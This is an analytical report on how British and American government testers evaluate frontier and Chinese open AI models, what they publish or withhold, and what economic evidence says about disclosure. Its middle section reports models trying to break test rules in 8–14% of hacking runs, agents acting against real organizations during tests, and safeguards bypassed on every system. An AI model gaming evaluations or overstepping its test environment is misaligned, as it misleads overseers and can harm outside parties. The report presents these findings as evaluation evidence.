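| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Network attack | Just under 7 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | V4 Pro | Network attack | More than 7 months |
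| Tom's Hardware, on Mozilla | Leading open models | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| HeadTopics, on Raschka | Leading open models | General index | Mostly 2 to 6 months |

CAISI's estimate of how far Chinese models lag fell from eight months to six between two reports, but this does not prove that Chinese developers were catching up, because the tests also changed. For GLM-5.2, CAISI left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro had done poorly, and added a new hacking benchmark.

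The GLM report also covered safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused the ten tasks that asked it to develop working attacks without stating a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did. CAISI measured whether it answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, so these results show only how easily people could misuse the model without modifying it.

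### The joint test of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 through its own service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the parameters by July 27. On July 23, the British and American government testers, UK AISI and CAISI, reported on its hacking abilities in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They found that it was the strongest open model they had tested but well behind the leading American models.

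One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. It measures how far a model gets towards turning each flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The best American models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

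The other test was the British institute's 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two most reliable American models had done so in six and seven. With so few attempts, Kimi K3's true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

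UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests they could run, and they based Kimi K3's overall hacking rating on ExploitBench alone, so the rating had a wider margin of error than those of other models. The simulated network had no defenders, did not penalize actions that would set off alarms, and had a route to the goal built in. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

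The testers had also switched off some of the American models' safeguards. Ordinary customers could not do this, but Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The gap between what a typical criminal could get from the American models and from Kimi K3 was therefore probably smaller than the gap in their scores.

Kimi K3's lag also depended heavily on the test. It was far behind in hacking, but HeadTopics reported that it was only 95 days behind on Raschka's general index.

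### What can make a score misleading

A low score may reflect weak elicitation, meaning that the testers failed to get a model to do its best. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes test results as lower bounds for this reason. A model has at least the abilities it shows in a test, and it might show more with a better prompt or better tools.

Small changes in testing can affect a model's score. GLM-5.2 scored 5% to 10% lower when CAISI tested it without a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics. Estimates of how far open models lag are especially vulnerable if testers get more out of some models than others. The British institute said it had made no special effort to optimize the open models, so it probably underestimated them slightly, which would make its estimate of the lag a little too long.

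Contamination has the opposite effect. In October 2026 the American center and Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, released DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry knowledge that has both harmless and dangerous uses. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale's policy chief, Max Fenkell, argued that governments need their own unseen tests because models "overfit" to widely shared ones. Scale has a commercial interest in that advice, but the gap between V4 Pro's results on the two software tests is consistent with his claim about overfitting.

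Private questions can also leak during testing. CAISI ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on its own cloud servers, so DeepSeek and Z.ai could not record the questions. It reached OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through cloud services, which could in principle allow those companies to record them.

Models can also break a test's rules, which may earn them credit for an ability they don't have. In July 2026 AISI published rates for five models, based on 475 hacking test runs each. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* listed them:

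| Model | Share of runs in which it tried to break the rules |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Realistic testing can be dangerous too. During tests that Britain's AISI ran in July, agents acted against real people and organizations. AISI, which disclosed the incident in August, found no evidence of lasting harm, but it began checking past evaluations for similar behavior and paused its riskiest hacking tests. It could not resume most of its testing until around October 1, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in September. AISI's new limits on internet access make its tests safer but could also make them less like the attacks they are supposed to predict.

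## What governments have published and what they have withheld

Britain's AI Security Institute used to share most of its results only with officials and the companies whose models it tested. Since December 2025 it has published much more, including scores for named American models. The American center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, but the reports it has published on particular models since mid-2025 all appear to be about Chinese ones. The White House keeps its newer system for reviewing American models secret.

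### What a tester can disclose

Suppose a government evaluator gives a new model 100 hacking tasks and the model solves 60. The evaluator could tell the public any of five things:

- that it tested the model
- how it ran the test, such as how many attempts it allowed and which safeguards it switched off
- an aggregate result, for instance that the best models now solve 60% of such tasks
- the score of the named model
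- the tasks themselves

If an evaluator discloses only that it ran a test, the public doesn't learn the result, but a legislator can ask for it. Publishing the method helps other specialists judge whether to believe a score. Publishing an aggregate result shows officials how fast the technology is moving, but a hospital choosing between two products needs scores for named models. Publishing the tasks lets outsiders rerun the whole test, but future models might then be trained on the answers. An evaluator can also publish some of these without the others, such as a named model's score without the method used to get it.

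| Record | What the public can read | What stays private |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, *Frontier AI Trends Report* | Trends from tests of more than 30 models, with methods in outline | Most individual models' scores, and details of high-risk tasks |
| UK AISI, hacking results published in 2026 | Scores for named models, with methods | Most of the institute's own tasks |
| CAISI, reports on Chinese models | Scores for named models, methods and several complete tests | Other tests, such as PortBench |
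| CAISI, evaluations under agreements with developers | The total, and very few reports | Nearly all the scores and methods |
| White House reviews under the 2026 framework | Whatever a developer chooses to say | The rules, the threshold and the results |

### Britain's first public overview

For its first two years the British institute shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. It changed course on December 18, 2025, when it published the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The report draws on tests of more than 30 models and concentrates on those released between 2022 and October 2025. AISI gives these main results:

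- **Hacking.** Models completed about half of apprentice-level tasks, up from roughly a tenth in early 2024. In 2025 the institute tested the first model that could complete tasks meant for people with more than ten years' experience. The length of task that models could finish unaided was doubling about every eight months.
- **Software.** By mid-2025 the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time on tasks that take a person at least an hour. In late 2023 they had succeeded less than 5% of the time.
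- **Biology.** Experts scored 38% on the institute's private biology questions. The best models beat them by up to 60%, which works out to a score of about 61%. In a separate study, non-experts who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory protocol for recovering a virus, compared with non-experts who had only the internet.
- **Safeguards.** The institute found ways around the safeguards of every system it tested. But one model took about 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier.
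- **Self-replication.** Success rates on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The institute measured this only in simplified, controlled settings and found no evidence of models trying it spontaneously.

A legislator could learn a lot from these figures about the speed of progress, but they are much less useful to a buyer because the institute set out to show trends, not to compare particular models or developers. Many of its charts track the best score so far, so the line never falls, even if a company releases a model that is worse than its last one.

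The safeguard comparison has a similar limit. It covers biological misuse, one of the areas developers defend most heavily. The institute identifies one of the two systems only as "Model B", so readers learn that much stronger safeguards are possible, but not who built them. The institute also withheld details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, so outsiders can't repeat those tests.

The institute said the public needed evidence about AI models because they were improving so quickly. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) adds that sharing tested evidence would build trust and help people see past "hype and misinformation". Ministers also wanted to highlight the institute's technical work. A publicly funded body that chooses which of its results to publish has some reason to favour impressive ones, although the report does warn that the institute may underestimate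 what models can do.

### British results for named models

In 2026 the institute began publishing findings about particular models much more freely. Its reports on Mythos Preview, on models' attempts to break the rules of its tests, and on the July hacking incident all named the models involved.

In July, the institute published its first assessment of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. The *Trends Report* had estimated that open models lagged by four to eight months in general, but that estimate came from outside data. In the July results, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol came first in a simulated attack on a company network, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The institute, a British government body, thus ranked the products of two American rivals by name, which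 it had avoided doing seven months earlier.

All these named results come from tests of hacking. The December report gives only trends for biology, with no similar ranking, even though it showed models overtaking experts in the subject.

Some British findings reach the public through developers' system cards instead, such as those for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable. These cards show that the developers gave the institute access and that its testers found real problems. But the developer writes the card, so if it lists four vulnerabilities, readers can't tell whether the institute found four or nine unless the institute publishes its own count.

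### The American record up to May 2026

In May 2026, NIST reported more than 40 evaluations while describing CAISI's agreements with developers, so these were probably tests of those developers' models.

The public had seen full reports on only a handful of models by then. NIST's news list includes two joint tests that the center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, ran with Britain on Anthropic and OpenAI models before their release. After the center became CAISI in June 2025, it published reports on three DeepSeek models that September, on Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking late that year, and on DeepSeek's V4 Pro in May 2026.

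CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations may cover only work done under agreements, which it didn't need to test the Chinese models. In that case, the public may have seen as few as two full reports from those evaluations. If the total covers everything, the public has seen about five. Either way, readers can't tell which models CAISI tested in the other evaluations, how many times it tested each one or whether any of them did badly.

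The emphasis on China in the public record follows from CAISI's official instructions. The administration's AI Action Plan, its main policy document on AI, directs CAISI to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models, as NIST explained when it released the first DeepSeek report. The center's list of duties on NIST's website includes assessing both American and adversaries' systems but doesn't mention publishing the results.

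These reports include American models for comparison, so the public has some official scores for them, but only on the tests that CAISI chose for studying Chinese ones.

CAISI is more open about its tests than its small number of reports suggests. It built and published the hacking challenges and the three mathematics tests that it used on V4 Pro. Besides PortBench, CAISI says it withholds a set of 30 malicious hacking requests and a test of whether attackers can hijack an AI agent through its email. Outsiders can therefore rerun much of the mathematics testing but have to trust CAISI's results on safeguards.

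### The June order and the instruction to stop

Executive Order 14409, the June 2026 order on AI testing, relies on a classified benchmark for hacking abilities. The National Security Agency (NSA) sets a secret threshold, and any model that passes it becomes a "covered frontier model", according to *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware).

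Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, acknowledges that there is a good reason to keep this benchmark secret, because an adversary who could study it might work out which attacks the American government can and can't detect. But Hickok objects that the order provides no substitute for publication. It doesn't require an unclassified summary for Congress or give the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch, a role in checking the process.

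Developers will presumably learn how their own models scored, but researchers and smaller companies will not know where the threshold lies. Hickok adds that many of the security professionals who protect critical infrastructure will not know either. If the NSA placed one company's model above the threshold and a rival's similar model below it, nobody outside the process could notice.

About a week after Trump signed the order, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the order. The Hindustan Times reported that CAISI kept testing models and working with other agencies, so the instruction mainly reduced what the public could learn.

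Security may not have been the only motive. Some officials saw the instruction as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing. Others complained that the order gave work CAISI was already doing to a new group. OpenAI took CAISI's side in talks with the administration.

The lack of public results mattered almost at once, in the dispute over foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos. The government reportedly imposed its ban because Amazon had found a way to make Fable search for software flaws despite its safeguards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that Anthropic called the weakness "narrow" and said other public models gave just as much help. When the government lifted the ban, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. Outsiders would need test results to judge whether the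 government had overreacted or Anthropic had played down a real danger.

### The reports that appeared afterwards

The center published some reports despite the halt. On July 17 it released its assessment of GLM-5.2, and on July 23 it published the joint report on Kimi K3 with its British counterpart. A report on GLM-5.3, another model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, followed in late September, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*.

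The Associated Press nevertheless reported on November 8 that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress had begun in August to ask why. The claim that publishing had stopped is too broad if it covers every kind of report, but much more accurate if it refers to assessments of American models. The administration may have lifted the halt without saying so, or made an exception for Chinese models, which would be consistent with the Action Plan.

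The two July reports also differ in how they present results for American models. The GLM-5.2 assessment gives scores for Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, so the public got an official measure of Mythos Preview even though most people could not use it. The text of the report by UK AISI and CAISI, published six days later, gives only averages for "the most cyber-capable U.S. models", without identifying them.

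Publishing full reports on only one country's models can mislead people even if every figure is right. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions more often than American models did, and someone who knew only that might conclude that weak safeguards are mainly a Chinese problem. But the British institute got past the safeguards of every system it tested. Readers need both results, which are compatible because a safeguard can be better than its rivals and still fail against an expert.

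Companies can also use an uneven record against their competitors. Anthropic cited the center's GLM-5.3 report in a publication about that model's hacking abilities and weak safeguards. Z.ai could find scores for some of Anthropic's models in the center's reports, but it had no recent American government report devoted to one of them.

When the center says nothing publicly about a new American model, it is now hard to tell whether the center never tested the model, found nothing alarming, or found something serious and told only the developer and security officials.

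### The confidential framework

In August, the White House withheld its testing rules. The June order had called for these rules, which are a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models.

Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the framework was supposed to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity and the protection of companies' intellectual property, and to settle which "trusted partners" would also get early access. The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold, but not the framework. A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) added that reviewers would have to keep models in highly secure facilities and log everyone who used them. Several officials would take part in each review, so no single agency would control it.

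The White House went through the framework with industry at staff-level meetings on August 4, but companies that were not invited did not learn what it contained. A small developer could therefore be working on a model that the rules might cover and not know what the government would ask the developer to do.

Even if the White House published these rules, the public might never see a test result. CBS News reported in September that neither the administration nor the companies have to release review results or say whether a company took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that the company had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive". A developer whose review went badly would have less reason to mention it.

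### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, requested the framework on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to government records with certain exceptions. On September 1 it sued two White House offices and the Commerce and Treasury Departments. The nonprofit argues that the executive branch is choosing which companies can release their products and which customers get them, without oversight from Congress or the public (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

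The administration replied that national security tests could involve classified information. Its spokesperson also defended withholding unclassified materials, saying their status did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*. The risk of revealing classified information justifies protecting the benchmark, but the spokesperson's remark gives no reason why the public should not read unclassified rules that several companies have already seen.

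In September, the White House science office released 132 pages with nearly everything blacked out. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, Marcus (2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had joined the discussions. Deana El-Mallawany, the nonprofit's lead lawyer on the case, told Marcus that such secrecy was "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and could lead to avoidable mistakes.

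The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In a letter of October 30, the Office of the National Cyber Director, acting for all four defendants, withheld every one of the 30 records it had found. An accompanying index describes them without revealing their contents, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarizes it:

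| Record | Length | Main grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 pages | National security, a cybersecurity law, and protection for internal and presidential communications |
| A draft executive order, dated May 24 | 7 pages | Protection for internal and presidential communications |
| 28 messages to AI laboratories, dated June 25 to September 17 | 46 pages | National security, the same cybersecurity law and confidential business information |

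The letter said that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the government could not separate out any part for release. The claim is most plausible for the messages, which name organizations that the government had cleared to use a covered model before release. The government took those names from companies' confidential customer lists, and knowing who had such a model would help hackers who wanted to steal it.

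The claim is harder to assess for the framework. Details of how agencies store models could help a thief, but it is less clear why all seven pages would. Courts generally don't let agencies withhold a policy they have adopted under the protection for internal deliberations, although the separate protection for presidential communications can cover final documents. The government's case for withholding the framework therefore probably depends more on its other grounds.

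The earliest message in this index is dated June 25, so the government was clearing partners about five weeks before it finished the framework. On June 26, OpenAI announced that it was previewing GPT-5.6 with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. The dates are consistent with the messages being about that preview, but the index does not identify the laboratories.

The messages also support part of Protect Democracy's complaint, since they show officials helping to decide who gets early access. They don't show officials deciding which models companies may release, and the June order rules out mandatory licensing. Allen also claims that the process has no legal authority of any kind. This is difficult to check because the government withheld the draft order, which is the record it identified as covering the process's legal basis.

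Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds by November 6. By then, the nonprofit had narrowed its request to the framework, its legal basis, the trusted partners and the terms of a related clearinghouse called GOLD EAGLE. It did not ask for test results, so the public would not learn how any model had scored even if the nonprofit won everything it asked for in court.

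## What publishing results changes

Buyers can use published test results to choose a better or safer model. Developers may fix a fault to avoid bad publicity. Legislators can draft rules and network defenders can prepare for attacks before a new ability spreads. Other scientists can look for mistakes in the test, so the evaluator has to defend its work.

The case for publishing results rests on what it adds to a confidential report, because some of the benefits of testing don't require publication. A tester can email a developer about a weak safeguard or brief a minister privately. In the account of its first year, the AI Security Institute expected developers to improve their safeguards once testers had told them about specific attacks. But private briefings can't reach every hospital and water company that needs a warning, and they don't inform buyers or outside scientists.

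Hardly anyone has measured the effects of publishing evaluation results for frontier models. Economists have studied disclosure for decades in markets such as food and health care, starting with whether governments need to make sellers disclose anything.

### Why sellers might publish on their own

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued that sellers who can prove how good their products are will do so, even if the products are mediocre. Economists call this unraveling. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews the argument and the evidence on it.

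In a hypothetical market, a product is equally likely to score 90, 60 or 30 on a test. Each seller knows its product's score and can prove it for free. Buyers pay $1 per point, and if a seller doesn't disclose a score, they assume it equals the average of all undisclosed scores.

If no seller publishes a score, buyers pay $60 for any product. A seller whose product scores 90 can get $30 more by publishing. Once those sellers publish, the remaining products all score 60 or 30, so buyers pay only $45 for them. Sellers with a 60 then gain $15 by publishing too. Buyers now know that any product without a published score has a 30, so its seller gains nothing by hiding the score. If markets worked like this, a law requiring disclosure would be a waste of money.

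The outcome changes if publishing costs $20. A seller whose product scored 90 still publishes, because the $70 left after that cost is more than the $45 price of a product without a published score. A seller whose product scored 60 doesn't publish, because it would keep only $40.

| True score | If publishing is free | If publishing costs $20 |
|---|---|---|
| 90 | Publishes and gets $90 | Publishes and keeps $70 |
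| 60 | Publishes and gets $60 | Stays silent and gets $45 |
| 30 | Gets $30 either way | Stays silent and gets $45 |

In this example, if publishing costs between $15 and $30, only the best product's result is published. A law requiring the other sellers to publish would be worth its cost only if the information helped buyers pick products that suited them or led sellers to improve. Forcing one seller with a 60 and one with a 30 to publish would cost them $40 in total, while buyers would pay the two of them a combined $90 with or without the law.

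### Why silence can pay

Once a developer has run a test, publishing the results usually costs almost nothing. Bad headlines are a larger drawback, mainly for products with bad results. But developers can benefit from withholding results even without these drawbacks.

Developers can hide bad results because outsiders often can't tell whether a test exists. The economist Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that sellers with bad results can pass as sellers who have no results. Imagine six sellers whose buyers pay $1 for each point they expect a product to score. Three sellers haven't tested their products, which would score 60 on average. The other three have scores of 90, 60 and 30. The sellers with the 90 and the 60 publish, and the seller with the 30 stays silent. The four products without published scores average 52.5, so the worst seller gets $52.50 for a product worth $30. A developer that leaves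 bad results out of a system card benefits in the same way.

A law requiring developers to publish every result wouldn't fully solve this, because developers could respond by testing less. Dranove and Jin give the example of a drug company studying fewer side effects because it would have to disclose what it found. A government evaluator avoids this problem by running the test itself.

Unraveling also depends on buyers being suspicious of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game in which one player knew a piece of information and could show it to another or withhold it. The informed players showed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players weren't suspicious enough of silence unless they played repeatedly and saw the results. A company that uses a coding assistant every day gets plenty of feedback on whether its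 code works, but almost none on whether the model would help someone make a weapon.

Real markets show similar behavior. Before a US law required nutrition labels, many makers of fattier salad dressings didn't disclose the fat content, and the fattiest dressings lost sales once disclosure became mandatory. Among one type of American health insurer, only about half voluntarily disclosed quality ratings. Some collected the data but told the ratings body not to publish it, so the cost of measurement can't have been their main reason for withholding it.

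The theory also assumes that buyers will pay for any improvement in quality, which is doubtful for safeguards. A customer gains little when a model refuses to help with a biological weapon, and may be annoyed when it refuses a harmless chemistry question. Even a developer with better safeguards than its rivals may not want to advertise them. Cigarette makers were reluctant to discuss the long-term harm of smoking even when their own brands were less harmful than others, because the subject could reduce demand for all cigarettes. British testers have got past the safeguards of every system they tested, so an AI company that advertised how much longer its safeguards held up would also be telling customers that they eventually failed.

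What AI developers publish looks more like selective disclosure than unraveling. DeepSeek's report on V4 Pro featured tests on which the model roughly matched older American models, while CAISI's broader set of tests put it further behind. Developers can also publish a document without revealing much. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve AI companies' published plans for managing catastrophic risks, and the scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Many companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, which makes it hard to know later whether they kept their word. A company that combined the best practices from all twelve plans would have scored 54%. The scoring required judgment and covered only what companies wrote, not what they did.

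### The companies that Gender Shades named

The best-known study of how AI companies respond to public test results is now dated, because it covers systems from 2017 and 2018. It followed up Gender Shades, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's audit of commercial software that labeled faces as male or female. The audit used photographs of members of parliament that were better balanced by sex and skin type than earlier collections. Buolamwini and Gebru sent their results to IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese service Face++ in December 2017, and named the companies publicly the following February.

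In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The gap in the table is the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates for any group.

| Company | In the first audit? | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Gap, May 2017 | Gap, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
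| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |

All three companies in the first audit released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for women with darker skin fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Errors for men with lighter skin barely changed, because the software already made very few. Amazon's product still misclassified almost a third of women with darker skin.

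This is good evidence that the companies could fix the fault quickly, but weaker evidence that publicity made them do it. Nobody had tested Amazon's and Kairos's products in 2017, so they may have improved as well. The first audit covered companies chosen partly for their market share, and large companies might have updated their products anyway. But Amazon was as large as the others, and IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they released their new versions.

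The study can't separate the effect of publication from that of private notice either. The companies had about seven weeks' warning and knew the results would become public. Raji and Buolamwini think it helped that the audit named several competitors at once, because a company that did nothing would look worse if its rivals improved.

Raji and Buolamwini's audit also exposed a misleading figure from IBM. IBM ran its own version of the audit and reported an error rate of 3.46% for women with darker skin, whereas the outside audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the answers its software gave with at least 99% confidence. Without an outside test, customers would have seen only the lower number.

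To make its training data more diverse, however, IBM used the website Flickr to collect photographs of people who had not agreed to appear in a face recognition dataset.

### NIST's public face tests

Fixing a system's errors on one task doesn't necessarily fix its errors on another, even in the same field. NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences examined 189 algorithms, including on the task of deciding whether two photographs showed the same person. The algorithms wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces, depending on the algorithm. A company could have fixed the problem that Gender Shades exposed and still sold software that wrongly matched photographs of different Black women.

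NIST had been testing face recognition products publicly since 2000, so it could also track their progress. In 2018 the best algorithm failed to find the right person in about 0.2% of searches of a large database, compared with 4% in 2014. In 2024 NIST again tested software for a related task, estimating a person's age from a photograph. On the same collection of visa photographs it had used in 2014, the best software's average error had fallen from 4.3 years to 3.1.

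These figures don't show how much of the progress came from publication. Between 2014 and 2018 the whole field adopted neural networks, which would have improved the software even if NIST had kept its scores secret. But the tests gave buyers, such as police forces and border agencies, a common comparison that no vendor controlled. NIST kept the photographs private and now accepts new software continually, so a vendor with a poor score can return with a better product. Participation is voluntary, though, and Amazon did not submit its software for the 2019 study.

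### The restaurant grades

For many years, the most persuasive evidence for publishing results came from restaurants. Los Angeles County had long inspected their kitchens, but diners seldom saw the scores. In November 1997 a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy kitchens. Within two months the county was issuing letter-grade cards for restaurants to put in their windows.

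Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, published in 2003, studied inspections and tax records for 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They reported three main effects:

- Inspection scores rose by about 5%.
- Restaurants with an A earned about 5% more than those with a B, whereas hygiene scores had made no difference to revenue before the cards.
- Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by about 20%.

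Their results also seemed to fit the theory of unraveling. Some cities in the county took months to make the cards compulsory, and until then, restaurants there could choose whether to display them. Voluntary and compulsory display had similar effects. But restaurants may have expected display to become compulsory soon, so Jin and Leslie warned against drawing strong conclusions from this similarity.

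The hospital figures were essential because higher inspection scores alone prove little. An inspector who knows that a B will drive customers away may start giving more As. Jin and Leslie used the drop in illness to argue that kitchens really had become cleaner.

Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, found that this result did not hold up. While designing a trial of restaurant grades in and around Seattle, they noticed that hospital admissions for foodborne illness varied too much to reveal even a 20% effect. They then reexamined Los Angeles using records from 1983 to 2009 instead of 1995 to 1999.

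The longer records showed that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Cases peaked around 1994 and then fell, both in Los Angeles and in neighboring counties. Jin and Leslie had compared Los Angeles with the rest of California, most of which had suffered less from the outbreak, so Los Angeles's recovery looked like an effect of the grades. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to Southern California counties that had not changed their restaurant grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect. The effect also disappeared when they corrected the statistical model and compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California.

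In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their original conclusion. They agreed that the drop in Los Angeles was insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California, but suggested that the grades might have improved hygiene in neighboring counties too. This explanation seems strained, since window cards in Los Angeles would have had to help neighboring counties almost immediately, and about as much as Los Angeles itself. *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness* (Handan-Nader and Ho, 2019) answered the reply.

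Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on revenue and inspection scores. Those findings suggest that diners paid attention to the grades and that restaurants tried to improve them. Without the hospital data, though, nobody can be sure how much of the rise in scores came from cleaner kitchens and how much from more lenient inspectors.

The correction is an argument for publishing methods and data. It took more than 15 years, even though Leslie shared his notes on how he and Jin had classified diseases and the state still had the old hospital records, some on magnetic tape. By then nearly 30 places around the world had adopted restaurant grades, and the illness finding had come up in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified. A mistaken finding from a government AI evaluator could influence policy in the same way, and outsiders would be much less likely to correct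 it if the records were secret.

### Crash tests and text searches

Published results helped to change the law on car safety. In 2000 Congress required the government to publish information on how likely cars were to roll over. Dranove and Jin credit this with encouraging the minimum rollover standards that followed in 2005. They mention the case only briefly and don't estimate how many lives it saved.

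Crash tests also show how narrowly manufacturers can respond to published results. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, began testing what happens when the front corner on the driver's side hits an obstacle. Carmakers strengthened many of their models. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger side of seven small SUVs that had earned its top rating for the driver's side. Only one performed as well. The published ratings had made drivers safer, but many companies had left the untested side weaker. The institute soon began rating that side too.

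Since 1992, NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) has given research teams the same documents and search tasks, then compared their results. Participants share what they learn at a yearly workshop, and anyone can download the tests and scoring programs. NIST reports that participants doubled the number of useful documents that a search returned, and that most commercial search engines now use methods first shown at the conference. IBM wrote that taking part had helped it improve its products.

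Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010) estimated in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* that every dollar invested in the program brought researchers $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits. Link, Rowe and Wood (2011) put public support for this kind of research at a modest total of about $29 million over two decades.

The estimate needs some caution because NIST commissioned the study, which relied on what researchers reported about the program's value to them. It may also be too low, because it counts benefits to researchers and not to everyone who uses a search engine. More importantly, researchers gained because they no longer had to build their own collections of documents and could compare methods fairly, not mainly because TREC embarrassed companies with bad products. This evidence supports publishing tests and methods, as the British institute does with Inspect,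 more than it supports publishing a ranking of named companies.

### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Disclosure has tended to work best when the measure was simple, the people who saw it could act on it, and the seller could fix any fault it revealed. Frontier AI only partly meets these conditions.

People often ignore complicated ratings. When General Motors gave its employees ratings of health insurance plans, they responded to the overall scores but not to the detailed ones. The letter grades in restaurant windows are even simpler, but a single grade for a frontier model would be hard to interpret because the same ability can be good or bad. A high hacking score would appeal to a company looking for flaws in its own software and alarm a hospital that might be attacked with the same model. Safeguards are easier to summarize. An evaluator could publish how many hours its experts needed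 to defeat them, although a more skilled team would need fewer.

Even clear ratings may influence few buyers. When the US government published ratings of health plans for its retired employees, only 0.7% changed their choice as a result, according to an estimate that Dranove and Jin cite. The information was worth about $160 a year to each person who changed, but only $1.11 on average across everyone. Many businesses can switch AI models more easily than a retiree can change insurers and doctors, so they may respond more strongly to a rating of coding ability. They have much less reason to respond to a rating of safeguards against misuse, since misuse would mostly harm other people.

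Pressure can also come from people other than buyers. In 1996 Congress amended the federal drinking water law to require large water utilities to mail their customers reports on contaminants. Customers could hardly switch to another water supply, yet Dranove and Jin report that in Massachusetts these utilities cut their total violations by 30% to 44% and their more severe health violations by 40% to 57%. This was probably because customers could complain to the utility and to elected officials, or because managers wanted to avoid a scandal. AI companies could face similar pressure from legislators, investors and their own staff. Stelling and colleagues point to research suggesting that AI companies often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects hiring or relations with regulators.

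Naming the company matters for this kind of pressure. When the British institute reported a 40-fold difference in the effort needed to break two models' safeguards, it did not identify the developers, so investors and legislators could not ask the developer with the weaker safeguards why it had fallen behind.

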